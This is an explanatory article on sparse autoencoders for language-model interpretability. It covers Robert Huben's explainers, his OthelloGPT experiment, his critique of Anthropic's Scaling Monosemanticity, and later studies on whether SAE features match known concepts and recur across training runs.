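# Robert Huben on the promise and limits of sparse autoencoders

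## What are sparse autoencoders, and what did Huben hope they would do?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal numbers of a larger one, usually a language model, to split those numbers into parts a person can recognise. Robert Huben helped bring the method to language models as a co-author of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues' *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Huben also wrote about it from June 2023 to late 2024 on the blog *From AI to ZI* and, as Robert_AIZI, on the forum LessWrong. Huben seems to have come from pure mathematics, since the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *PhD Alumni* page lists a Robert Huben with a dissertation on ordered groups.

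In March 2024, Huben said that SAEs had "a ton of promise" while discussing an experiment in which Huben's own SAE had missed most of the features known to exist in a small model trained on Othello games. Huben expressed doubts most plainly in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a June 2024 response to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applied the method to the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. Huben granted that SAEs find features people can interpret, but thought nobody had shown that they find the particular feature somebody needs, or all the features in an important area such as safety.

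### From activations to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer holds a long list of numbers called an activation. This list can be treated as a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per number. Much of this research studies the residual stream in transformers, the design behind most language models. The residual stream is a vector that each layer reads from and adds to.

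Early interpretability work looked for meaning in single neurons, each of which supplies one number in the list. This had limited success because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the model stores more features (directions in the space that stand for properties of the text) than it has dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions has only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so any further features must overlap with others and interfere with them. Cunningham and colleagues point out that superposition can help the model only if each feature is rarely active.

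In June 2023 Huben published an explainer that recast the search for these directions as a problem in linear algebra. It rests on two conjectures. The first is that activation space contains special directions that match human concepts, that any activation is a weighted sum of a few of them, and that this breakdown explains what the model does. In Huben's example, an activation equals 2 × royal + 0.5 × male + 3 × young, which a person could interpret as representing the word "prince". The second conjecture is that the coefficients are sparse, with only a few nonzero on any one token, and never negative.

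If both conjectures hold, researchers could interpret a model in three steps. They would find the feature directions, work out which human concept each one represents, and then calculate how much of each feature any new activation contains. SAEs are aimed at the first step and also help with the third. Researchers name the concepts themselves or use another language model to do it.

The second conjecture matters more than it may seem to. Suppose the feature directions are the columns of a matrix F, with n rows (the dimensions) and h columns (the features). If x lists the amount of each feature, the activation is y = Fx, and interpreting the model means recovering x from y. With more features than dimensions, this is impossible in general, because some nonzero combination of features always sums to zero. For example, three directions in a plane could be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The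 first plus the second minus 1.41 times the third is zero, up to rounding, so adding that combination to x leaves y unchanged.

Sparsity can make it possible to recover the features from an activation. Suppose only one of the three features is ever active at a time, in a positive amount. Every activation then lies on one of three rays from the origin, and the ray identifies the feature. With up to k features active at once, the answer is unique if every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, because two different answers would differ by a combination of at most 2k directions that cancels out. Ten random directions in 256 dimensions are essentially always linearly independent, but four directions in a plane never are.

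All of this assumes that somebody already knows F. For a real language model nobody does, and nobody knows h either.

### The network and its loss

An SAE tries to learn the directions and the amounts together. It takes in an activation y and computes

c = ReLU(Wy + b)

z = Dc

where W, b and D are learned and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each row of W measures how far y points in one direction. The bias b sets a threshold: Cunningham and colleagues found it to be negative in practice, which keeps a feature switched off when y overlaps with its direction only slightly. The vector c holds the resulting feature activations and serves as the SAE's estimate of x. The columns of D are the dictionary, the SAE's estimate of F, and z is the activation rebuilt from them. Training adjusts the learned numbers to make the following loss small:

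loss = ‖y − z‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of c, multiplied by a constant α that the researcher picks. A larger α gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. The dictionary directions have to keep a fixed length, or the network could lower the penalty without using fewer features, by making the directions longer and the entries of c smaller. The training doesn't use labels.

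The 2023 paper also tied the weights, making D the transpose of W, so that the same direction both detects a feature and rebuilds it. In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, an October 2023 post, Huben liked this partly because it is easy to explain (the vector was far along X, so the reconstruction adds back some X), but he thought the available measures of interpretability were too coarse to settle whether to tie the weights. Such details have varied since, but the basic arrangement has lasted, and *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) still describes an encoder, a decoder and a sparsity constraint on a wide middle layer.

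The L1 penalty can lead an SAE to represent an activation with different directions from the ones the model used. Suppose the model produced the activation (1, 1) by adding one unit of (1, 0) to one unit of (0, 1). An SAE with (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) in its dictionary can reconstruct it perfectly in the same way, with an L1 norm of 2. It can also reconstruct it perfectly with 1.41 units of (0.71, 0.71), with an L1 norm of 1.41. The second reconstruction lowers the loss by 0.59α, so training favours it. A mixture that includes t units of (0.71, 0.71) has an L1 norm of 2 − 0.41t.

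If the first direction stood for "French" and the second for "verb", the SAE would activate a single "French verb" feature. That feature would be easy to interpret, but the model had combined two separate facts, and the SAE would not show either one separately on this input. The loss does not depend on how the model put the activation together. How much this matters in practice depends on the data, since a direction for a pair is worth including in the dictionary only if the two features occur together often enough.

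### Planted features and a real model

Huben's explainer translated *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge at the AI safety company Conjecture, for readers who think in linear algebra. The three researchers began with artificial data, so that they would know the true features. They drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions to serve as features and combined about five at a time to make some 15 million activations. To imitate real data, they made some features more common than others and some pairs more likely to appear together.

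They then trained SAEs on the mixtures and compared the learned dictionaries with the planted directions. For each planted direction, they took the closest learned one, measured the cosine similarity between the two (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular), and averaged the results. Recovery was nearly complete for values of α from about 0.03 to 0.3, and for dictionaries from one to eight times the true number of features. This surprised Sharkey, Braun and Millidge a little, because they had thought an SAE might reconstruct the data well from the wrong directions. That did happen when α was too low, with small reconstruction error but poor recovery. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features, though on a real model it is much easier to measure than recovery.

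The same method gave less clear results on a language model of 31 million parameters. With no known answer to check against, the team looked for indirect signs that a dictionary had reached the right size. The appearance of dead units, which are dictionary entries that never activate, suggested about 100,000 features in a 256-dimensional space. The loss curves flattened at around 32,000 but gave no confident estimate. The team also compared dictionaries of different sizes, expecting SAEs that had found the true features to agree with one another, but this test did not work on the real model.

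Huben found the figure of 100,000 alarming because, at that ratio of features to dimensions, the method might be hard to scale to a full-size model. The explainer gives three possible reasons for the gap between the toy data and the real model. The conjectures about how language models represent things could be wrong, the SAEs could have been too small or trained too briefly, or the toy data could have lacked something that real activations have, such as noise, many more features or other kinds of correlation between them. Better engineering could fix undertraining, and better toy data would at least show where the method fails. If the conjectures are wrong, though, the plan itself is at risk, and these experiments could not distinguish between the three explanations.

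Huben also disagreed with the report about what a dictionary learns when it is too small. The report predicted that such a dictionary would learn blends of features, or only the most common ones. Huben noticed in the report's chart that a dictionary half the right size agreed very well with larger ones, and guessed that SAEs learn the true features one by one, from most to least frequent. If that is right, they learn rare features last, however important those features are.

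### The 2023 paper

Cunningham, Ewart, Logan Riggs, Huben and Sharkey applied the method to the residual streams of two small open language models, Pythia-70M (512 dimensions) and Pythia-410M (1,024 dimensions). The version in the proceedings of ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, lists Huben first, so some later work cites it as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024). A grant from Open Philanthropy supported Huben's work. In a comment under the October 2023 post, Huben mentioned not having been "on the training side of the project" and deferred to the co-authors on how best to build an SAE.

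A single training run took under an hour on one graphics processor. To measure interpretability, Cunningham and colleagues used an automated procedure from OpenAI. GPT-4 reads five text fragments on which a feature is strongly active and writes a description of the feature. GPT-3.5 then uses the description to predict the feature's activation on each token of ten other fragments, half of them strongly activating and half random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The first five features in one dictionary, which nobody had picked for quality, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The feature that scored 0.55 was for the letter W and words that begin with it. GPT-4 described the one that scored −0.11 as "actions performed by a subject or object".

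The team scored 150 features for each method at each layer of Pythia-70M. In the early layers, the SAE features scored well above random directions, the model's own coordinate axes, and two standard statistical techniques, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis. But by layer 4 independent component analysis did about as well, and in the final layer the SAE had almost no advantage. The team acknowledges that SAEs may work less well there, but also suggests that late features are harder to describe from input text alone because they are defined by their effect on the output.

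A second experiment asked whether the features do anything. It used indirect object identification, in which the model reads that Alice and Bob went to a store and that Alice gave a snack to someone, and should supply "Bob". The researchers ran the model on a variant with another name, say Vanessa, in Bob's place and saved the feature activations at one layer. They then ran the original sentence and edited the residual stream at each token along a chosen set of features:

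x′ = x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ) fⱼ

Here x is the residual stream vector, fⱼ is a dictionary direction, cⱼ is its activation on the original sentence and c̄ⱼ is its activation on the variant. If the chosen features carry the name, the model's predictions should move towards those it makes for the variant. On 50 test sentences, at layer 11 of Pythia-410M, SAE features brought the predictions as close as PCA components did, with fewer features and smaller edits. A dictionary trained with α = 0 did not show this advantage, so the advantage came from sparsity. The team's own post, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, acknowledges that PCA can match the target exactly with enough components, while the SAE cannot, because it never reconstructs the activation perfectly.

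This is better evidence than the scores are that SAE features affect the model's output, although it covers one well-studied task. The team also examined individual features by hand. One responded mainly to apostrophes, and removing it mostly lowered the probability the model gave to a following "s", as hoped.

The researchers' larger hope in the paper was enumerative safety, which means listing and understanding all of a model's features so that people could guarantee the model will not, for instance, deceive them. That guarantee requires a complete list, and the team wrote in their post that they had not found all the features. When they replaced the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token, rose from 25 to 40. In a preliminary run on GPT-2 small, with an SAE trained partly to preserve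 the model's output, the increase was 2.6. The team left open whether better training would eliminate the remaining increase or whether some features are not directions at all.

In an appendix to the paper, the team also reported that accuracy traded off smoothly against sparsity as they varied α, with no bend in the curve to suggest a natural value. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split activations into sparse parts, but said that confirming it would need many more experiments.

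## Can a sparse autoencoder find features already known to be in a model?

In March 2024, Huben tested SAEs on OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on the board game Othello. Researchers had already worked out how it represents the board, so they nearly had a list of the features an SAE ought to find, which nobody has for a real language model. Huben looked for what he named "called-shot" features, which the researcher picks before training the SAE.

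### A model with a known answer

Two Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. OthelloGPT receives a game as a list of moves, with one token per square, and predicts which moves could legally come next. Its input never includes the board, and its training games consist of random legal moves, so they contain no strategy to learn. But whether a move is legal depends on who owns the nearby discs, and a disc can change owner many times.

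Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) recount in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* that Kenneth Li and colleagues built the model and first trained linear probes to read each square as black, white or empty. These probes got more than 20% of squares wrong. Neel Nanda and colleagues then relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, and accuracy rose above 99% from the end of layer four onwards. They also changed the model's behaviour by editing activations along the probe directions, which is evidence that the model uses the board information as well as containing it.

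Each of the 64 squares has three possible states, which gives 192 targets. Anyone who knows the game can understand them, and a linear probe can find a direction for nearly all of them.

### Huben's experiment

Huben trained his own version of OthelloGPT, with 25 million parameters, eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. He trained it on 640,000 games, compared with 20 million for the original, and its error rate in predicting legal moves was 5%, compared with the original's 0.01%.

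He then trained a probe for each square, with one direction per state. Each probe gives an activation three scores, a, b and c. Adding the same amount to all three doesn't change the probe's prediction, so only their differences matter. Huben therefore measured the first state by a − ½(b + c), and the other two in the same way. The probes misclassified about 10% of squares, but 180 of the 192 measures had an AUROC above 0.9. The other 12 were for the four central squares, which have discs on them from the start. Huben took the 180 as his targets and used 0.9 as the threshold for SAE features, though he called it "semi-arbitrary".

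Huben trained the SAE, which had 1,024 features and tied weights, on activations from layer 6. About 122 features were active at a time, and the reconstruction left 17% of the variance unexplained. Huben was satisfied with 122 because exactly 64 of the 192 square states are true in any position. An SAE that had learned those states would need 64 active features for the board, plus some for whatever else the model represents.

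Only 9 of the 180 targets had a matching SAE feature, and all 9 were for a square being empty. For occupied squares, the highest AUROC was 0.86 in a corner and 0.83 elsewhere. Huben pointed out that empty squares and corners are the easier targets. A square outside the centre is empty if its token has not appeared in the game so far. A disc in a corner can never change colour, so it belongs to whoever played there. The SAE mostly missed the targets that depend on keeping track of flips.

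Huben repeated the training with ten random seeds, changing only the SAE's starting weights and the order of the data. The corners and the ring of squares around the centre came up repeatedly. Only the corner features scored above 0.9 at telling own discs from enemy ones. Huben suggested that the inner squares might be more prominent in the data or the model's activations, but had not tested either idea.

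He also looked for features that marked legal moves, since predicting those is the model's only task. Several seemed to do this well, but on inspection some turned out to mark empty squares, where every legal move must land.

Other features were interpretable but didn't match any target. One was strongly active when squares F2 to F6 were all white, and more weakly active when E2 to E6, one column over, were all white. Huben found this astonishing. He could not analyse most of the features, though, because he found patterns much harder to spot in Othello boards than in English text.

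Commenters suggested trying earlier layers and untying the weights, and Huben did both within days. Untying the weights helped a little, mainly in layers 2 to 4, where the SAEs already did best. He then added a note to the post correcting the headline number from 9 of the 180 targets (5%) to 33 (18%). The new figure is the one to use for Huben's result, although the post's title still has the old one. In the layer 3 run whose map he posted, all but one of the matches were in the board's inner and outer rings, and the other was in the ring between them.

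### What one counterexample can establish

A model may contain a human-understandable ontology, meaning a set of concepts that a person would naturally use to describe what the model represents. Huben concludes that even if it does, and SAEs find interpretable features in the model, they have not necessarily found that ontology.

One case is enough to show this if both premises are true in it and the conclusion is false. In OthelloGPT, the probes support the first premise, and features like the one for F2 to F6 support the second. The conclusion is false for the SAEs Huben trained, because 147 of 180 targets have no matching feature even in the corrected result. So evidence that an SAE's features are interpretable, which is mostly what the 2023 paper offered, is not enough to show that the SAE has found the concepts somebody cares about.

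The OthelloGPT result is little evidence of how often this happens, because it comes from one model, which Huben chose for its unusually clear targets. Squares on a board may also be harder or easier for an SAE to find than concepts in text. Replying to criticism as Robert_AIZI, Huben called the result "an n=1 demonstration" and said that he had put more emphasis on the word "may" in his claim than readers had. He also left open the possibility that some "magic ingredient" in training would make an SAE find the human ontology. He worried about a much more capable AI that had both a human-understandable ontology and an alien one. Researchers might find many interpretable features in it and still miss the ontology they could have understood best.

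### Objections and replies

The most detailed criticism came from Joseph Bloom, who had trained SAEs on OthelloGPT with Andy Arditi. Bloom argued that "you don't get to pick the ontology". A probe shows that a linear classifier can read certain information from the model, but not that the model has a separate direction for each square. Nobody understood OthelloGPT's algorithm well enough to say what an SAE should find. On this view, the fact that Huben's SAE didn't find the features Huben expected doesn't mean it failed.

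Huben agreed that researchers cannot choose the ontology, and said this was part of what interested him. His reply is reasonable if the aim is to learn whether SAEs will find concepts that people already have, but it is weaker as a criticism that the SAE misdescribed the model. The history of the probes supports Bloom on this point, since the first researchers to look for the board used the wrong categories. However, Nanda's interventions suggest that the own/enemy/empty directions play a part in the model's predictions, which is evidence for Huben's view.

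Bloom's second argument was that the L1 penalty biases the SAE towards combined features like "French verb". Even if the model represents A, the SAE might learn one feature for "A and B" and another for "A and not B". Huben called this a plausible failure mode that someone should test.

A short calculation shows why his test would miss such features. Suppose a feature is active in a fraction r of the cases where A is true, and never when A is false. A random true case then beats a random false one with probability r, and ties with it otherwise. Ties count as half, so

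AUROC = r + ½(1 − r) = ½(1 + r)

If "A and B" is active in half the cases of A and never active without A, its AUROC for A is 0.75. It would need to cover 80% of the cases to reach 0.9. But the two features together identify A perfectly, so Bloom predicted that combinations of SAE features would be good classifiers of the board.

Lawrence Chan's main concerns were that Huben's OthelloGPT was too weak and that its natural features might not be board positions. Huben had mixed feelings about whether a better model would change the result. He thought clearer features should be easier for an SAE to find, but linear probes had found the board even in his version, so it was worth knowing if SAEs could not. He added that if SAEs worked only on very well-trained models, it would be unclear whether large language models were trained well enough.

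Arditi's group had already trained SAEs on layer 6 of the original model, with several dictionary sizes and L1 penalties, and reported "extremely similar results". This makes it unlikely that the weak model was the cause, though the group never wrote up its experiments and gave no count to compare with Huben's. Another commenter working on the original model also found few features for single squares in the later layers and more in the middle ones. That would make sense if the model first computes the state of the board and then uses it to determine which moves are legal.

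The SAE may have been undertrained. One commenter judged from Huben's plots that 10 or 100 times more data would be reasonable, and Huben listed more data as a next step. A follow-up in June 2024, using Huben's code and layer 3 of his model, kept the amount of data the same and varied how the SAE enforced sparsity. The ordinary L1 penalty gave 29 matches, and no penalty gave one. The best alternative, which keeps the largest 70 activations and shrinks the rest, gave 45. The training method matters, but even with the best one, three quarters of the targets had no match.

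Another possible cause is the games themselves. If long runs of same-coloured discs are common, an SAE may lower its loss by learning runs instead of individual squares, and better training would not change that. The feature for F2 to F6 is what this explanation predicts. If this explanation is right, the dictionary reflects the statistics of Othello as well as the workings of OthelloGPT.

### Reading the board from several features

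In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) ran a test close to the one Bloom had wanted. They trained over 500 SAEs on the original OthelloGPT and over 500 on a similar model of chess, using 300 million tokens for each SAE. Huben trained on about 21 million activations, counting repeats, so the longer training also partly addresses the complaint about undertraining.

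They scored the SAEs in two ways. Both use F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the fact is true when the feature is active) and recall (how often the feature is active when the fact is true). The first score, coverage, looks for one good feature per fact. For each fact g about the board, it takes the best F1 that any single feature f achieves, and then averages over all the facts:

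coverage = mean over g of [ max over f of F1(f, g) ]

The second score, board reconstruction, measures how well the features together predict the board. Using 1,000 games, the researchers found every feature for which some fact about the board was true at least 95% of the time the feature was active, even if the feature missed many cases. On another 1,000 games, they predicted a fact whenever any of its features was active, and compared the resulting board with the real one. A chess feature for "white pawn on e4, white knight on f3" could therefore help predict both squares. The best scores were as follows.

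| | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on the trained model | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Combinations of features do recover most of the Othello board, so Bloom's prediction was largely right. The score is more impressive because Karvonen and colleagues left out empty squares, the only targets that Huben's first SAE had matched. The random model's low score shows that the result depends on what OthelloGPT learned in training.

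Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) point out in *From States to Dynamics* that the scoring code for coverage divides by all 192 square states but ignores the 64 empty ones, so an SAE cannot score above 0.667 on Othello. If that applies to the published scores, 0.52 corresponds to an average F1 of about 0.78 on the other 128 states, and the random model's 0.27 to about 0.41. A feature that is always active has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p) for a fact that is true a fraction p of the time, which is 0.4 when p is a quarter. The random model's score may therefore reflect very little information about the board, and single features on the trained model may identify square states more accurately than the table suggests.

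A narrower form of Huben's claim still holds. He asked whether individual features match the targets, and many do not. But Karvonen and colleagues show that an SAE can keep nearly all of the board, spread over features for larger patterns, whereas a reader of Huben's post could have concluded that his SAE had lost most of it. It is still hard to know which features to combine. The researchers worked that out from games with known boards, but anyone who has such labels can train a linear probe, which scored higher. Without labels, a person would have to notice that many features with different descriptions all imply the same fact.

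Combining features does not always work, either. A linear probe scored an F1 of 0.93 at predicting whether the player to move could give check, so the information was present in the model. The best single SAE feature reached 0.54, hardly better than the 0.52 from a model with random weights, and the reconstruction method reached only 0.27. The SAE did nearly as well as the probe (0.92 against 0.96) at predicting whether a player could capture *en passant*, a rare pawn move. Forks, in which one piece attacks two others, are a less fair test because the probe scored only 0.68, and the model may not represent them linearly.

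The choice of SAE also makes a large difference. Cao and colleagues compared eight types on layer 5 of the original OthelloGPT, each with 8,192 features and roughly 180 to 260 active at a time. Their reconstruction scores, which reflect how much of the board the features capture together, ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. In a wider sweep of settings, coverage never got much above 0.5. More than two years after Huben's post, none of the newer designs had produced a clean feature for every square.

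### Later studies of Othello features

Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) judged SAEs more favourably in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*. They trained SAEs with ten seeds at each layer of OthelloGPT and mapped which squares the best features could classify. Corners and edges stood out in layer 1, and central squares became more prominent in later layers. The maps for linear probes looked more scattered, and they concluded that SAEs give more distinctive and disentangled features than linear probes do.

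That comparison does not answer Huben's question, because neither set of maps gives the number of known targets that an SAE found. The SAE maps count the squares that appear among the top 50 features with an AUROC above 0.7, a much lower threshold than Huben's. The probe maps show how many of the model's neurons point in a similar direction to the probe for each square.

Du and colleagues also reported features for "stability", meaning that a disc can no longer change colour. These were most common in layers 2 to 4, close to where Huben's SAEs had done best. In one run, the two highest scores in layer 2 were 0.950 and 0.948, both for corners. Since a disc in a corner is always stable, a feature for a stable corner is the same as a feature for an occupied corner, one of the easy cases Huben had identified. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their stability features may combine simpler facts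 about corners and edges.

Zhang (2026), in the master's thesis *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, worked in the opposite direction from Huben, starting with the SAE features and looking for a rule to describe each one. The model has six layers and plays on a 6 × 6 board. For each feature, Zhang trained a decision tree to predict from about 700 yes-or-no facts about the game whether the feature would be active. The tree's F1 was above 0.99 for 35.8% of the features in the first layer and 6.8% in the last.

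Many of the clearest rules were very simple. One feature was active exactly when nobody had yet played on a certain square, which for most squares means that the square is empty. Later layers had fewer such features, even though a linear probe could recover the board state with 98% accuracy at the fifth of the six layers. A high share of interpretable features therefore does not guarantee a complete set of board features, as Huben had argued.

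Zhang attributes the features that resist explanation to the model's own representations, because replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's output barely affected the model's accuracy on legal moves. That result isn't enough to show this, since training rewarded the SAEs for preserving the model's predictions and more than one dictionary could do that.

The thesis also tested whether the model uses board facts that the SAE has spread over several features. At the fifth layer, Zhang switched off ten features related to the opponent holding a particular square. This raised the total probability the model gave to moves that would be legal only if the opponent did not hold that square from 20% to 34%. Switching off an unrelated feature left the probability at 20%. The ten features therefore carried at least part of a fact that a linear probe can read from one direction. Zhang ran all of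 these interventions on a single game, so they cannot show how many features are needed to represent a typical square.

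## Do the features found mean what their labels say, and do they recur?

With OthelloGPT, Huben had a list of known targets to check an SAE against. No such list exists for a commercial language model, so researchers mostly label each feature by reading the text that activates it. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, Huben questioned how well these labels fit and whether another SAE would find the same features.

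Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Huben first praised the method for still finding interpretable features in a production model, and for letting researchers use those features to change what the model does. When they fixed one feature at ten times its highest normal activation, Claude began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic briefly offered an altered version of the model as "Golden Gate Claude".

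Huben especially liked a feature for errors in code. It was active on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It was also active on other mistakes, such as dividing by zero. When Templeton and colleagues set it to three times its maximum activation, Claude made up an error message for correct code. At minus five times the maximum, Claude ignored a real bug and gave the output the program would have produced without the bug. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature, although the researchers suspected that many other features represent other kinds of code error.

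### Labels and weak activations

Templeton and colleagues named the Golden Gate Bridge feature after the texts that activate it most strongly, nearly all of which refer to the bridge. To check the label, they had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the whole context) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations scored well, but weak ones often didn't, and weak ones are far more common. Huben compared the label to calling water "the drowning liquid", because he estimated by eye from the graph that it fits less than 10% of the feature's activations. At the median activation, the text had nothing to do with the bridge.

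The researchers chose the four features they rated this way because their interpretations were straightforward, so the labels of typical features may fit worse. They reported the problem with weak activations themselves and suggested that the feature might be weakly active for related things, such as other San Francisco landmarks, that overlapping directions might interfere with each other, or that the label might be slightly wrong. They also expected very weak activations to mean little, because rounding them down to zero barely affects the reconstruction.

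Huben thought an inaccurate label matters more for some uses of a feature than for others. If someone found a feature for being "aligned with human flourishing", they could hold it at ten times its maximum activation, where the label should fit. But if they shut down the AI whenever the code-error feature was active too often, there would be too many false alarms, because the feature is also active on many things that aren't code errors. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss some real errors.

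Logan Riggs, one of Huben's co-authors on the 2023 paper, replied by suggesting that each activation be weighted by its strength, because removing strong activations does more damage to the model's predictions. Suppose the bridge feature has a strength of 10 on 100 tokens about the bridge and a strength of 1 on 900 other tokens. The label fits only 10% of the activations, but these make up 53% of the total strength (1,000 of 1,900).

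Riggs agreed that weak activations can still matter. For example, the model might compute a third feature by adding the bridge feature to one for positive sentiment. A person who understands only the strong activations couldn't explain the third feature when both inputs are weak. Weak activations of several features might also combine to represent deception, although Riggs noted that the code-error experiment is some evidence against this. Huben said this kind of limitation worried him. He suggested ignoring a feature unless its activation reaches about 50% of its maximum. The labels would then fit much better, but some tokens might have no labelled features. He had already asked Anthropic to plot how many tokens have at least one feature above a given fraction of its maximum, which would show how serious that problem is.

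### Relevant features and missing features

Huben's larger concern was the probability that an SAE finds a feature given that the feature is important, which better labels would not address. Templeton and colleagues instead measured specificity, the probability that a feature's label is relevant given that the feature is active.

Suppose a model represents 100 things that matter for safety, and an SAE has features for 30 of them. If each of these features is relevant 95% of the time it is active, the specificity is 0.95, but the probability of finding an important feature is 0.30. Ignoring weak activations might raise the specificity to 0.99, but the probability would still be 0.30. Someone reading through the dictionary would see 30 good features and couldn't tell that 70 were missing.

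Huben wrote that Anthropic had not addressed this, but Templeton and colleagues ran a related test. They took lists of things Claude knows about and looked for a feature for each one. Claude could name all the London boroughs, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. Frequently mentioned chemical elements almost always had a feature, while rarely mentioned ones usually did not.

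The pattern was similar for cities, animals and foods. A concept had about an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency in the text was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. A feature counts as live if it is ever active in a large sample. The 34-million-feature SAE had about 12 million live features, so the threshold was around one in 12 million. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion live features. This fits Huben's 2023 guess that SAEs learn features from most to least frequent. It is also a problem for safety if the most worrying concepts are rare in ordinary text.

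A concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, much as combinations of SAE features identified squares on the Othello board.

Riggs suggested training the SAE on many texts that contain the feature one wants. An SAE his team trained only on chess data found only chess features. Huben said this matched his intuition and proposed training SAEs on different mixtures of English and Arabic to see when a feature for Arabic appears. Selecting texts this way could help with called-shot features, but someone has to know in advance what to look for.

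### Do the same features appear again?

Even without a list of known concepts, researchers can check whether different SAEs trained on the same model learn the same features. Huben did this in *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* (June 2023), using six SAEs that Hoagy Cunningham had trained on the same 128-dimensional activations from a tiny language model. The SAEs started from different random weights, and their dictionaries had between 256 and 8,192 features. For each feature in a smaller dictionary, Huben found the closest feature in a larger one and measured the cosine similarity between the two.

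The similarities formed two groups. One was near 1, meaning nearly the same feature appeared in both dictionaries, and the other was near 0.3, about what Huben got by comparing random vectors. More than 90% of the features in the 256-feature dictionary recurred, compared with fewer than 25% in the 4,096-feature one. Larger dictionaries still had more recurring features, but the number of non-recurring features grew faster.

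Huben speculated that the recurring features were the "real" ones. He thought the others might be dead, might be fitting noise, or might be meaningful features that the larger dictionary had missed.

Huben returned to the question in 2024 with the features that Anthropic had listed as relevant to safety. He took 22 from the 1-million-feature SAE, looked for related descriptions in the list for the 34-million-feature SAE, and found 7. The biological weapons feature had a clear match, but the features for phishing, spying on someone and enriching nuclear material had none. Huben concluded that SAEs do not find a consistent set of features. Even if one feature in Claude could solve AI alignment, he wrote, finding it might depend on the random seed.

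A commenter objected that Anthropic's lists were probably incomplete, and was 80% confident that a search of the larger dictionary would find matches for at least some of the missing features. Huben agreed that this was plausible, but some pairs in the lists matched so neatly that he doubted Anthropic had found them by checking at random.

The objection seriously weakens the tally. If both SAEs had the same safety features and Anthropic had published a random third of them from each, about a third of the first list would appear in the second, which is close to 7 out of 22. The tally is therefore compatible with anything from poor to perfect recurrence.

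Comparing the dictionaries directly avoids this problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of eight sizes on GPT-2 small. In the 1,536-feature dictionary, 657 features had no close match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in the 768-feature one. That number is unsurprising, since the larger dictionary had room for 768 more features. But unmatched features, such as one for the phrase "make sure", generally improved the smaller SAE's reconstructions when added to it, so they contained information that it had missed.

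Leask and colleagues also found that larger SAEs combine features. They trained a second SAE on a large SAE's 49,152 dictionary directions to see whether those directions were sums of simpler parts. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, Germany and famous people, among others. The parts resembled features from smaller SAEs. The split was approximate, because the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

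A small dictionary might have separate features for "blue" and "square" while a larger one has "blue square". Neither feature would then recur, although the larger dictionary still represents both properties. In Claude, a San Francisco feature from the smallest SAE became eleven narrower features in the largest. So when a feature has no match in a dictionary of another size, as in Huben's tally, the concept may still be represented. Such missing matches do support his view that SAEs have no fixed list of features. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task.

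### The effect of the random seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with the same dictionary size on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one, making the average similarity as high as possible. They did this twice, first comparing the directions that detect features and then the directions that rebuild the activation. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each comparison.

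Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared only 42% of their features. SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. SAEs with more features shared a smaller percentage of them, as in Huben's 2023 results, while longer training increased the overlap.

Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One was for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. This partly answers the question Huben left open, because at least some unshared features are meaningful ones that another SAE missed.

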